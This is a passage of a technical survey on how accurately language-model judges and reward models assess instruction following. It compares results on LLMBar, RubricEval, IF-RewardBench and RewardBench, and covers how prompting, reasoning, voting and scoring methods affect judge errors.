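People graded most of the responses in IF-RewardBench, but in practice a model usually applies the checklist. *RubricEval*, published in March 2026, tests how well models do this. The judge model gets an instruction, a response and a single requirement, and must decide whether the response meets that requirement. The test has 3,486 such decisions, and its requirements come from existing collections in which people wrote or verified them.

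Models also produced most of the gold labels, in several steps:

1. Four judges marked each response's whole checklist. The researchers discarded every requirement on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges marked each remaining requirement separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the item went into the Easy set, which has 2,034 items.
3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the reasons for the items still in dispute. If those two agreed, the item went into the Hard set, which has 1,452. The researchers discarded the rest.

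This procedure was more reliable than a simple vote. In a trial on 506 human-labelled decisions, the four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. When they did not, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, but when the two reasoning models agreed with each other, their verdict was right 85.4% of the time.

The final labels still contain a good deal of error. Two people labelled a random sample of 160 items, discussing any disagreements, and their answers matched the gold labels 85.0% of the time (95% Wilson confidence interval about 79% to 90%), with a kappa of 0.702. If the people were right, even a perfect judge would lose about 15 points. The labels also favour judges that reason like the models that helped produce them. On the Hard set, o3 had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet requirements), at 84.8%, but it had helped decide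 the labels for that set.

GPT-4o, which many researchers have used to mark checklists, scored 55.97% on the Hard set, where guessing would give 50%. The set is difficult by design because it contains only requirements on which four other verdicts had conflicted twice, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-4o gets almost half of ordinary requirements wrong. It scored 84.4% on the Easy set, from which the researchers had also removed everything that the four judges found uncontroversial.

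The errors are large enough to affect practical comparisons. In *RubricEval*, three judges marked the same responses by one small model. When they marked whole checklists without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 gave the model a score of 55% and GPT-4o gave it 80%. When they marked one requirement at a time and gave reasons, the three judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%. A checklist clarifies what the judge has to decide, but the score still depends heavily on the judge.

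*RubricEval* also breaks down four judges' results by type of requirement. GPT-4o judged 71.2% of all requirements correctly, but 66.8% of those about format and structure and only 61.3% of those about order. The other three judges did better on order than overall. A program can check many requirements of this kind, such as whether the output is valid JSON, so some evaluators use programs for whatever code can verify and a judge for the rest.

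## How accurate are judges on natural and adversarial pairs?

Judges' accuracy depends heavily on the kind of pair. In 2023, with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 chose the better response 93.5% of the time on LLMBar's natural set and 73.1% of the time on its adversarial set. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 32.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The best judges of 2026 do much better on the adversarial pairs but still often fail to notice when a response breaks a precise requirement.

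### The results from 2023

Zeng and colleagues tested five language models as judges, along with three smaller models trained on preference data. Two are AlpacaFarm reward models, one trained on people's choices and the other on choices made by language models. The third, SteamSHP, reads both responses and picks one. The last two columns of the table show roughly how often each judge was right in both orders and how often it was wrong in both, calculated from its accuracy and positional agreement.

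| Judge | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial, right in both orders | Adversarial, wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 68% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% | 48% | 27% |
| Falcon 180B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 17% | 22% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 77.0% | 32.6% | 20% | 55% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 32.0% | 9% | 45% |
| Reward model, people's choices | 70.0% | 38.0% | 38% | 62% |
| Reward model, models' choices | 68.0% | 31.1% | 31% | 69% |
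| SteamSHP | 63.5% | 31.1% | 26% | 63% |

Falcon scored 47.6% mostly because it switched its choice on 60% of the pairs when the responses swapped places. LLaMA 2 switched less often, but it usually chose the wrong response in both orders. The order of the responses doesn't affect the AlpacaFarm reward models. But even the one trained on people's choices scored the wrong response higher in 62% of the adversarial pairs, so a chatbot trained on its scores would learn to give that kind of response.

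Zeng and colleagues also ran GPT-4, ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 and PaLM 2 on three older collections, including MT-Bench and LLMEval², whose pairs were not guaranteed to have an objective winner. The four models had similar accuracy on these collections, with both the plain prompt and a more elaborate one. On LLMBar's adversarial set, the stronger models and the better prompts were clearly more accurate. Zeng and colleagues conclude that LLMBar is a better test for choosing a judge.

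Noisy labels can explain part of why judges score similarly on the older collections, because random errors in the labels shrink the differences between judges. But if only 89% of the labels in the adversarial set were right, the 41-point gap between GPT-4 and ChatGPT there would still be about 32 points. The older collections probably contain few pairs in which a judge has to choose between an attractive response and one that follows the instruction.

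LLMBar's natural set supports this explanation. Its labels are as carefully checked as those of the adversarial set, yet the accuracies of PaLM 2, ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 and Falcon are within six points of one another. On the adversarial set, they spread over almost 29 points. Objective labels alone therefore separated these four judges only slightly, and much less than attractive wrong responses did.

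### What a score below 50% means

A judge that could not tell two responses apart would score about 50%, so that inability cannot explain LLaMA 2's 32.6% on the adversarial set. Reversing all of LLaMA 2's verdicts would have raised its accuracy on that set to 67.4%, higher than PaLM 2's, but lowered its accuracy on the natural set from 77.0% to 23.0%. LLaMA 2 evidently favored some feature that usually appears in the better response in natural pairs and in the worse one in adversarial pairs.

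LLaMA 2 and the reward model trained on models' choices both seem to have favored a well-written answer on roughly the right subject over a plain answer to the actual question. LLaMA 2 scored 19.0% on Neighbor and 25.5% on GPTInst, where the worse response is a competent answer to a different question, but 55.3% on GPTOut, where the worse response is deliberately unhelpful. The reward model scored 17.9%, 20.7% and 59.6% on the same three subsets.

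A simplified model shows how one habit could produce both a respectable natural score and a very low adversarial one. Suppose a judge correctly checks the instruction on a share c of the pairs and picks the more attractive response on the rest. If the more attractive response is also the better one in a share a of those remaining pairs, then

accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a.

Suppose also that the worse response is always the more attractive one in the adversarial set. Then a is zero for that set, and the adversarial score equals c. For LLaMA 2, c would be 0.326, and its 77.0% on the natural set would make a about 0.66 for that set. The model could have reached 77% while checking the instruction on only a third of the natural pairs, because the more attractive response was usually the right choice. For GPT-4, c would be 0.731, and a would be about 0.76 on the natural set.

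In the real pairs, the worse response is not always the more attractive one, and some adversarial items are hard for other reasons, such as requiring the judge to recognise that a plan for a time machine cannot work. The calculation still shows why a judge's score on natural pairs can greatly overstate how often the judge checks the instruction.

A judge's adversarial score is a poor estimate of how often it will be wrong in use, because that also depends on how common adversarial pairs are. If 5% of the pairs a judge compared were like LLMBar's adversarial ones and the rest were like its natural ones, ChatGPT would be right 76.7% of the time and GPT-4 92.5%. If half were adversarial, their accuracy would be 55.5% and 83.3%. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably varies a lot between applications.

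### How much of the gap comes from the filter?

ChatGPT's score is low partly because of the test's design. The filter removed every candidate pair that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, so their average accuracy on the remaining pairs couldn't exceed 50%. This limit does not apply exactly to the published scores, because Zeng and colleagues later corrected some pairs and tested ChatGPT with different prompts. They still warn that the set is especially hard for ChatGPT.

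Researchers had criticised this kind of filtering before LLMBar. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. A new model can beat the one used in the filter just by making different mistakes, because the filter has removed many of the examples the new model would get wrong. In the extreme case, even a model that rarely makes mistakes would score zero on a test made entirely of its own errors.

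Phang and colleagues measured the effect on language-understanding tests. When they filtered a test with one model, another version built on the same pretrained model almost always fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. They advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model used to filter it. On LLMBar, PaLM 2 beat ChatGPT by 3 points on the natural set and by almost 29 on the adversarial set. An unknown part of the larger gap comes from the filter.

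The filter can also change the ranking of other models. In MNLI, one of the tests that Phang and colleagues used, models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of their models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After they filtered the test with their strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The scores were so close together that a few examples could change the order. LLMBar did not have this problem in 2023, because GPT-4 was much stronger than the model used in the filter and the scores were widely spread.

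LLaMA 2's score is better evidence of a real weakness than ChatGPT's, because Zeng and colleagues did not use LLaMA 2 in the filter. If the two models had made unrelated mistakes, pairs selected for ChatGPT's errors would not have been especially hard for LLaMA 2. One possible explanation, suggested by Phang and colleagues, is that weak models rely on the same easily learned shortcuts. A filter based on one weak model would then collect examples on which those shortcuts fail, and other weak models would score below chance on them, while a stronger model that doesn't rely on the shortcuts would do better.

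The reward model trained on people's choices is further evidence of shared biases, because its training labels didn't come from ChatGPT. The other AlpacaFarm reward model is less independent because its labels came from AlpacaFarm's model judges, and Zeng and colleagues took the four judges for their filter from that same group.

Attractive wrong responses can push scores below chance even when the pairs aren't filtered. Zeng and colleagues hand-picked their 89 pairs that have wording constraints, rather than filtering them with ChatGPT. With a prompt that included general rules for judging, ChatGPT scored 28.1% on these pairs, LLaMA 2 scored 21.3% and PaLM 2, which had been above chance on the main adversarial set, scored 19.1%. When a judge can't easily check a constraint, it may rely on writing quality instead, which favours the wrong response in these pairs.

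The filter therefore probably makes ChatGPT look worse relative to other models than it is, but it does not explain the whole gap between natural and adversarial scores. Several models, including some that were not used to choose the pairs, preferred attractive responses to ones that followed the instruction.

### Weighting and sample size

Zeng and colleagues average four subset scores to get the adversarial score, although the subsets differ greatly in size. GPT-4 did best when prompted to write its own criteria and answer before judging.

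| Subset | Pairs | GPT-4's accuracy with its best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | 85.4% |
| GPTInst | 92 | 89.7% |
| GPTOut | 47 | 72.3% |
| Manual | 46 | 83.7% |

Giving the subsets equal weight produces the published score:

(85.4 + 89.7 + 72.3 + 83.7) / 4 = 82.8%.

Giving every pair equal weight produces a higher one:

(134 × 85.4 + 92 × 89.7 + 47 × 72.3 + 46 × 83.7) / 319 = 84.5%.

The first calculation counts each GPTOut pair almost three times as much as a Neighbor pair, and GPTOut was GPT-4's weakest subset with the best prompt. With the plainest prompt, its weakest subset was Neighbor, so the second calculation, which weights every pair equally, lowers GPT-4's score from 73.1% to 71.2%. The best prompt therefore improves on the plainest by 9.7 points in the first calculation and 13.3 in the second.

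The choice of average can reverse a ranking. With equal weight for subsets, GPT-4 did slightly better when it first wrote only its own answer (82.6%) than when it first wrote only its own criteria (82.0%). With equal weight for pairs, writing criteria scored higher, at 83.4% to 82.8%. Both methods are valid, but equal weight for subsets treats the four kinds of trap as equally important, while equal weight for pairs weights each kind by how many of its pairs survived collection. These differences are too small to matter in practice, but anyone comparing published scores needs to know which average each score is.

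The natural set's 100 pairs also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% Wilson interval is about 87% to 97% for GPT-4's 93.5%, about 70% to 86% for ChatGPT's 79.0%, and about 68% to 84% for LLaMA 2's 77.0%. These intervals count each pair as one observation because its two orders are not independent tests. GPT-4 is clearly ahead of both, but 100 pairs are too few to tell which of the other two is better, or whether GPT-4's best prompt, which scored 96.0%, is really better than its plain one. For GPT-4's 72.3% on the 47 GPTOut pairs, the interval is 58% to 83%.

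Bowman and Dahl explain why improvements become harder to detect as models become more accurate. A few thousand examples are typically enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same proportion of errors, takes about a hundred times as many. A set of 100 pairs is therefore too small to compare judges that are nearly always right.

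### Judges in 2026

Wen and colleagues tested 15 newer judges on LLMBar's adversarial set for their IF-RewardBench paper. The table shows eight of them, with their results on two other tests. "Precise constraints" is the Precise Instruction Following part of RewardBench 2, where the judge must pick the one correct response out of four. The last column shows the Kendall correlation on IF-RewardBench when judges compared responses without a checklist.

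| Judge | LLMBar Adversarial | Precise constraints | IF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 79.4% | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.1% | 68.1% | 0.288 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 88.1% | 64.4% | 0.133 |
| GLM-4.6 | 86.8% | 51.3% | 0.270 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3% | 71.3% | 0.456 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 38.1% | 0.054 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.7% | 40.0% | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 33.1% | 0.000 |
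| Chance | 50% | 25% | 0 |

With every pair weighted equally, Gemini 3 Flash scored about four points higher than GPT-4's best result from 2023. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored higher than GPT-4 had with the plain prompt. Wen and colleagues used a different prompt, which told the judges to put instruction following first, and some of the newer models reason at length before answering. Even so, the adversarial pairs have clearly become much easier for good judges.

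Llama 3.1 8B was still slightly below chance, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 49%. Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, a reward model built on the same Llama model, scored 44 points higher. A small model trained to judge can evidently get most of LLMBar's adversarial pairs right.

Some of that improvement may be specific to the test. LLMBar's adversarial pairs have been part of the widely used *RewardBench* since 2024, and Malik and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned reward models to do well on that benchmark. But Skywork also did very well on Focus, which uses LLMBar's method with new prompts, so Skywork seems to have learned to recognise off-topic answers in general, though Focus is an easier test.

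Scores from November 2026 are higher again. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested four recent language models on all 419 LLMBar pairs, showing each pair in both orders and asking only for a verdict and a probability. The GPT-4 figures below are recalculated from the 2023 subset scores so that every pair counts equally.

| Judge | All 419 LLMBar pairs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 91.4% |
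| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% |
| GPT-4 (2023), best prompt | 87.2% |
| GPT-4 (2023), plain prompt | 76.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 74.2% |

These totals combine the natural and adversarial sets, but they still limit the size of the gap between them. If Opus 5.5 was right on 90% to 100% of the natural pairs, it must have been right on about 89% to 92% of the adversarial pairs, a gap of at most about 11 points. Under the same assumption, the cheaper Haiku 5.5 was right on only 66% to 69% of the adversarial pairs, a gap of at least 20 points. The strongest judges have mostly overcome the weakness that Zeng and colleagues found in 2023, but some inexpensive judges released in 2026 still have it.

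Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. They cost much less to run than a model that reasons, and their accuracy on LLMBar ranged from 64.0% to 88.5%. On RM-Bench, which varies style and correctness separately, all of them lost accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Of these models, Jev lost the least, at 12.9 points, while the other 13 lost between 15.0 and 33.1. GPT-5.6 without reasoning also lost 11.3 points.

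In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on chat quality and safety, but 13.5 points behind on RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate. Jev was also right on 99.8% of the items that 13 other judges all got right, so it rarely made an error that none of them made. This fits the idea that judges share weaknesses, though some items may be hard for any judge or mislabelled.

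Wen and colleagues describe LLMBar as close to saturated, meaning that good judges have little room to improve on it. The human annotators were each right on perhaps 97% of the pairs, so Opus 5.5 may still be a few points behind a careful person. Opus 5.5's 95% interval is about 88% to 94%, which includes GPT-5.6's score with reasoning. LLMBar is still useful for identifying weak judges, but it no longer helps much in choosing between strong ones.

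### Precise constraints

Skywork is much more accurate on Focus than on Precise Instruction Following, the two instruction-following parts of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues report 98.4% on Focus, which tests whether a judge recognises off-topic answers, and 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following, where the wrong responses are on topic but break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u". (Wen and colleagues got 64.4% on the second part, a difference of three items.) Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much smaller gap, with 80.5% and 61.9%. It was 18 points behind Skywork on Focus, but their difference on the 160 Precise Instruction Following items is too small to show reliably which is better.

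A score of 66.3% with four responses is better than the same score on pairs, because chance is 25% rather than 50%. If the correct response beats each of the three wrong ones independently with probability p, it beats all three with probability p³. Since 0.872³ is about 0.663, Skywork would be right on roughly 87% of pairs.

The three comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same correct response. If a judge gives that response a low score, the response will probably lose to several of the others. The formula fails even for random guessing, where p is 0.5 and p³ is 12.5%, although the chance of picking the correct response out of four is 25%. Without assuming independence, Skywork's accuracy on pairs could be anywhere from 66.3% to 88.8%. It would be 66.3% if the correct response lost to all three others whenever it lost at all, and 88.8% if it only ever lost to one. The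 estimate of 87% is close to the top of this range.

Overall scores can hide this weakness. Outside its Ties part, RewardBench 2 has 1,763 items, and only 160 of them test precise constraints. If every item counts equally, a judge could fail all 160 and still score 91%. *Skill-RM* (2026) still listed Skywork's 84.1% on RewardBench 2 as the highest among the trained reward models it compared. Without Ties, and with items weighted equally, Skywork's published results give a score of about 89.2%. That is close to the 88.5% that Opus 5.5 with reasoning scored on Subramanian's sample of 300 items, which apparently also left out Ties.

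The judges of 2024 did even worse on the program-labelled IFEval pairs in Preference Proxy Evaluations. Frick and colleagues report accuracies between 54% and 64%, compared with 52% for the length-only baseline. Claude 3.5 scored 57% or 58%, depending on the prompt, although it picked the correct solution to a maths problem 86% of the time.

An earlier Skywork reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 96.2% on Focus and 61% on the IFEval pairs. A judge can often spot an off-topic answer from its first sentence, but has to count sentences to notice that a response has 24 instead of 25.

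These results suggest that natural pairs can also be hard to judge. Nobody planted the errors in the IFEval pairs or selected the pairs to mislead a judge, yet the 2024 judges were not far above chance. GPT-4's 93.5% on LLMBar's natural set is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on natural errors that are hard to see, since the manual cleaning probably left those out.

### Ranking several responses

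IF-RewardBench is harder again, because its judges have to put up to eight responses in order and several of them may break different requirements. Wen and colleagues measure the result with Kendall's correlation. If a judge puts C of the labelled pairs for an instruction in the right order and D in the wrong order, without ties, the correlation is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

A judge that orders nine pairs correctly and two incorrectly has a τ of (9 − 2) / 11, or about 0.64. The version that Wen and colleagues use also allows for ties, which lower a judge's score less than wrongly ordered pairs do. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2.

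When judges marked each requirement on a checklist, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest correlation of the models, at 0.609, which means it put about 80% of pairs in the right order. GPT-5.1 reached 0.525, DeepSeek V3.2 reached 0.395 and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.089. People who had not worked on the gold labels reached 0.755, or about 88% of pairs, so these labels are hard to reproduce even for people.

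Without a checklist, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the judges tested on IF-RewardBench, at 0.513. Skywork scored highest of the dedicated reward models, at 0.133, which means it ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly. On LLMBar's adversarial set of 319 pairs, Skywork, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were within two pairs of one another, but they were far apart on IF-RewardBench. IF-RewardBench thus separates judges that score similarly on LLMBar, as LLMBar did for judges that scored similarly on older tests.

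Many of the mistakes are missed violations. Wen and colleagues calculated separate F1 scores for requirements that a response had met and requirements it had broken. An F1 score is high only if a judge finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.909 on met requirements and 0.681 on broken ones, while people scored 0.923 and 0.744. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.882 and 0.496, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.801 and 0.151.

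A high score on met requirements is easy to get because responses met about 75% of them. A judge that marked every requirement as met would score roughly 0.85 on that measure while finding no violations. Such leniency is a serious problem in training, where a response with a missed violation gets the same reward as a successful one.

Judges were most accurate on requirements about numbers and format. They were least accurate on those about style or the social situation, where the gap between models and people was also widest. *RubricEval* found almost the opposite for GPT-4o, which was less accurate on format than it was on average. These results are hard to compare because *RubricEval* kept only requirements on which several judges had disagreed.

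Judges' performance without a checklist also depended on the setting. DeepSeek V3.2's correlation was 0.397 for single messages, 0.257 for longer conversations and 0.208 for instructions with a system prompt. Part of the last drop comes from judges favoring the user's instructions when they conflict with the system prompt. Accuracy also fell as instructions included more requirements. Responses from stronger models were harder to rank than those from weaker ones, probably because they were better and differed less from one another. A judge's accuracy on an older model's responses may therefore overstate how well it will judge a newer model's.

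## Which ways of judging reduce the errors?

Better prompts and scoring procedures can remove many of a judge's errors on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. On other tests, the same changes often make little difference, and some make judges less accurate.

### LLMBar's prompting methods

Zeng and colleagues started from their plain prompt, which asks only which output is better for the instruction, and tried several additions:

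- **Rules.** The prompt lists three rules. The judge should put carrying out the instruction ahead of qualities such as helpfulness and detail, count both more and less than the instruction asks for as a fault, and avoid biases such as favouring one position.
- **Criteria.** Before it sees the outputs, the model writes up to three questions about what a good response to this particular instruction would do. It then uses them when it compares the outputs.
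- **Reference.** The model first answers the instruction itself, under a prompt that asks for concise answers, and then has its own answer beside it when it judges.
- **Both orders.** The judge compares the outputs once in each order and explains each verdict. If the verdicts conflict, it reads both explanations and makes a final choice.

The table gives GPT-4's results.

| Prompt | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Adversarial positional agreement |
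|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| Rules | 95.5% | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Rules, brief explanation first | 94.5% | 76.6% | 87.6% |
| Rules, both orders | 94.5% | 80.1% | 96.0% |
| Rules and criteria | 93.0% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| Rules and reference | 95.5% | 82.6% | 88.0% |
| Rules, criteria and reference | 96.0% | 82.8% | 88.2% |

On the adversarial set, the rules alone account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points that separate the plain prompt from the best one, and they require no extra calls to the model. Having the model also write criteria and a reference takes two more calls and adds only two points.

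The best prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 2.5 points on the natural set, where GPT-4 already made few errors. It removed about 38% of GPT-4's errors there and 36% on the adversarial set, so it may have been about equally effective on both. But the natural set has only 100 pairs, and the gain there amounts to five verdicts out of 200.

Most of the gain on adversarial pairs came from those in which the worse response answers a different question. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 85.4% on Neighbor and from 76.6% to 89.7% on GPTInst. On GPTOut, where the worse response is a deliberately unhelpful answer to the right question, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 72.3%, a difference of about two pairs.

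The best prompt also raised the adversarial accuracy of the four weaker models. PaLM 2 rose from 60.7% to 69.5%, and Falcon from 47.6% to 51.3%, just above chance. ChatGPT rose from 32.0% to 38.9% and LLaMA 2 from 32.6% to 43.4%, but both stayed below chance. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about a point when the prompt included one or two worked examples with the rules, and it fell to 78.9% when several copies of the model debated in different roles.

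GPT-4 became more consistent when it judged each pair in both orders and then reconciled its conflicting verdicts. With the rules and a brief explanation, it was right in both orders on about 70% of the adversarial pairs, wrong in both on 17%, and changed its verdict with the order on 12%. After reconciling, these shares were 78%, 18% and 4%, so it settled most of the conflicts correctly. Its accuracy was still no higher than with the rules alone, because reconciling only recovered the accuracy lost by adding explanations.

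### The same methods with more models

Five models are too few to show whether a method works in general. In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested all 375 combinations of 25 open models and 15 judging procedures on four datasets with human labels. They used both LLMBar sets, 200 pairs from MT-Bench, and 411 from InstruSum, where the instruction is to write a particular kind of summary of an article. The table shows average accuracy over the 25 models for five of the procedures.

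| Procedure | LLMBar Natural | LLMBar Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 74.7% | 53.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% |
| Explain briefly, then choose | 73.6% | 53.6% | 70.2% | 64.9% |
| Write criteria and a reference, then choose | 76.6% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Analyse each response alone, then compare | 76.4% | 61.8% | 69.7% | 63.8% |
| Compare one quality at a time, then decide | 77.1% | 42.3% | 72.5% | 62.3% |

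The benefit of each method depends heavily on the dataset. Comparing one quality at a time produced the best averages on LLMBar's natural set and MT-Bench, but nearly the worst on the adversarial set. A likely reason is that the attractive response wins on general qualities such as fluency, which outweigh its failure to follow the instruction. Writing criteria and a reference helped on both LLMBar sets but not on the other two datasets.

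The best procedure also depends on the model. Analysing each response alone was best for the ten weakest models, while criteria with a reference worked better for the ten strongest. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gained 18.5 points on the adversarial set from the procedure that suited it best, while the 405-billion-parameter version gained 4.7 from its own best procedure. Weaker models tended to gain more overall, with a correlation of −0.455 between a model's accuracy with the direct prompt and its best gain.

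These best gains are probably overestimates. The researchers picked the best of 14 alternatives separately for each model and dataset, so some will have scored highest partly by chance, especially on the 100 natural pairs. The averages in the table avoid this problem and show much smaller effects.

Choosing a better model usually matters more than choosing a better procedure. The models' ranking with the direct prompt was almost the same as their ranking averaged over all 15 procedures, with a correlation of 0.983.

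### Reasoning before the verdict

Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 judged the adversarial set less accurately when they explained their verdicts first, even though reasoning before answering often helps models with problems such as arithmetic. With the rules in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 76.6% when it explained first and 80.8% when it didn't. They found that the explanations often favoured the more polished output. PaLM 2's score fell further, from 65.2% to 55.1%, and its positional agreement fell from 72.1% to 39.6%.

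Judges may also choose the wrong response after explaining its flaws accurately. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts on adversarial pairs. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described weaknesses in the worse response but still picked it.

The example in the paper is less convincing. The instruction asks for a witty headline summarising an article about a study that links spinach to intelligence. The judge chose "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!", but the headline with the gold label was a question about whether spinach is the new brain food or "Just Another Leafy Green". Many readers would agree with the judge, since its choice contains a pun and states the finding.

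By 2026, reasoning appeared to help models judge responses. For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in two models and measured how well the models ranked responses.

| Judge and method | Kendall correlation with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6, with a checklist | 0.422 | 0.284 |
| GLM-4.6, comparing pairs | 0.270 | 0.253 |
| Qwen 3 32B, with a checklist | 0.285 | 0.253 |
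| Qwen 3 32B, comparing pairs | 0.129 | 0.106 |

The correlation fell in all four cases, but only GLM-4.6 with a checklist lost much.

The two experiments differ in both the kind of reasoning and the task. GPT-4 wrote a brief explanation because the prompt asked for one, whereas GLM-4.6 and Qwen 3 have a built-in mode for long reasoning before they answer. Recognizing an off-topic response takes little analysis, and writing a short explanation may lead the judge to prefer the better-written response. The requirements in IF-RewardBench more often call for counting words or working out which condition applies.

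A result from ReIFE suggests that the kind of reasoning matters even on LLMBar. Liu and colleagues tested 38 language models with the direct prompt, and OpenAI's o1-mini, which was built to reason at length, had the highest adversarial score, 88.6%. GPT-4o scored 84.5%, although it beat o1-mini by five points on the natural set.

More reasoning doesn't always reduce judges' errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models on rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and on checking answers against an answer key. None of these tasks tests instruction following, though the last is similar to marking one item on a checklist. On the answer-checking task, using low instead of medium reasoning effort didn't change the judges' accuracy or the share of their errors that were too lenient. Average accuracy was already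 96.5%, which left little room for improvement.

### Repeated verdicts

A judge can also answer several times, with some randomness, and go with the majority. If each verdict on a pair has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only about 35% of the time. Voting therefore favors the verdict the judge already tends to give, so it doesn't help on pairs the judge usually gets wrong.

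The measured gains from using several verdicts are modest. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, when GLM-4.6 used a checklist, its correlation rose from 0.422 with one verdict to 0.460 with three and 0.484 with five, then stopped improving. Without a checklist, seven verdicts raised it from 0.270 to 0.304. In ReIFE, a majority of nine verdicts with brief explanations had the same average accuracy as a single direct verdict, 66.2%.

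Votes from different models may not help much either, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with three inexpensive language models on rubrics for essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

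### Scoring responses separately

Side-by-side comparison may itself make judges easier to mislead. Jeong and colleagues compare this to an interviewer choosing between two engineers. The interviewer may favour the more fluent speaker over the one with better technical skills. Scoring each candidate alone could keep the interviewer's attention on what the job requires.

To test this, they had each judge either choose between two responses or score each one without seeing the other. With scoring, the response with the higher score counted as the preferred one. They used LLMBar's adversarial set, with the general rules in the prompt, and 1,131 human judgments from the first turn of MT-Bench.

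| Judge | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, side by side | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Separate scoring was better on the adversarial pairs, but its lead shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge to two with GPT-4o. It was worse on MT-Bench for every judge.

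Part of this reversal may come from how the researchers calculated the scores. On LLMBar, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which almost never produces a tie. On MT-Bench, which allows ties, they used the single score the model gave. Two good responses can easily get the same whole-number score, and such a tie probably counted against the judge whenever people had preferred one of the responses.

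Zeng and colleagues had found little difference between separate scoring and side-by-side comparison for GPT-4. With the rules in the prompt, its accuracy on the adversarial set was 80.8% with either method, using scores from 0 to 9 and counting ties as half right. Weighting every pair equally, as Jeong and colleagues did, changes these figures to 81.4% for separate scoring and 81.0% for side-by-side comparison. The two papers nearly agree on separate scoring and differ mainly on how well GPT-4 compares outputs side by side, perhaps because they used different versions of the model. Separate scoring was less useful for ChatGPT, which gave both outputs the same score on 41% to 62% of pairs, depending on the subset and prompt.

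Jeong and colleagues also tried a combination called PREPAIR, in which the judge analyses each response alone and then compares them (ReIFE includes the same procedure). It raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's adversarial accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. When the judge wrote the same kind of analysis while seeing both responses, these two models reached only 37.6% and 68.7%, so most of the gain came from analysing the responses separately. GPT-4o scored 86.2% whether it analysed them separately or together.

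### Reference answers

A reference gives the judge an example of a correct response, but a judge that misreads an instruction is likely to make the same mistake when it writes its own reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tested whether references from a stronger model, GPT-4o, work better for 11 open models acting as judges. The table shows the judges' average accuracy.

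| Prompt | LLMBar Adversarial | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's direct comparison | 61.7% | 74.6% |
| LLMBar's reference prompt, judge's own answer | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| LLMBar's reference prompt, GPT-4o's answer | 66.3% | 74.5% |
| New prompt, no reference | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| New prompt, GPT-4o's answer | 74.9% | 76.7% |

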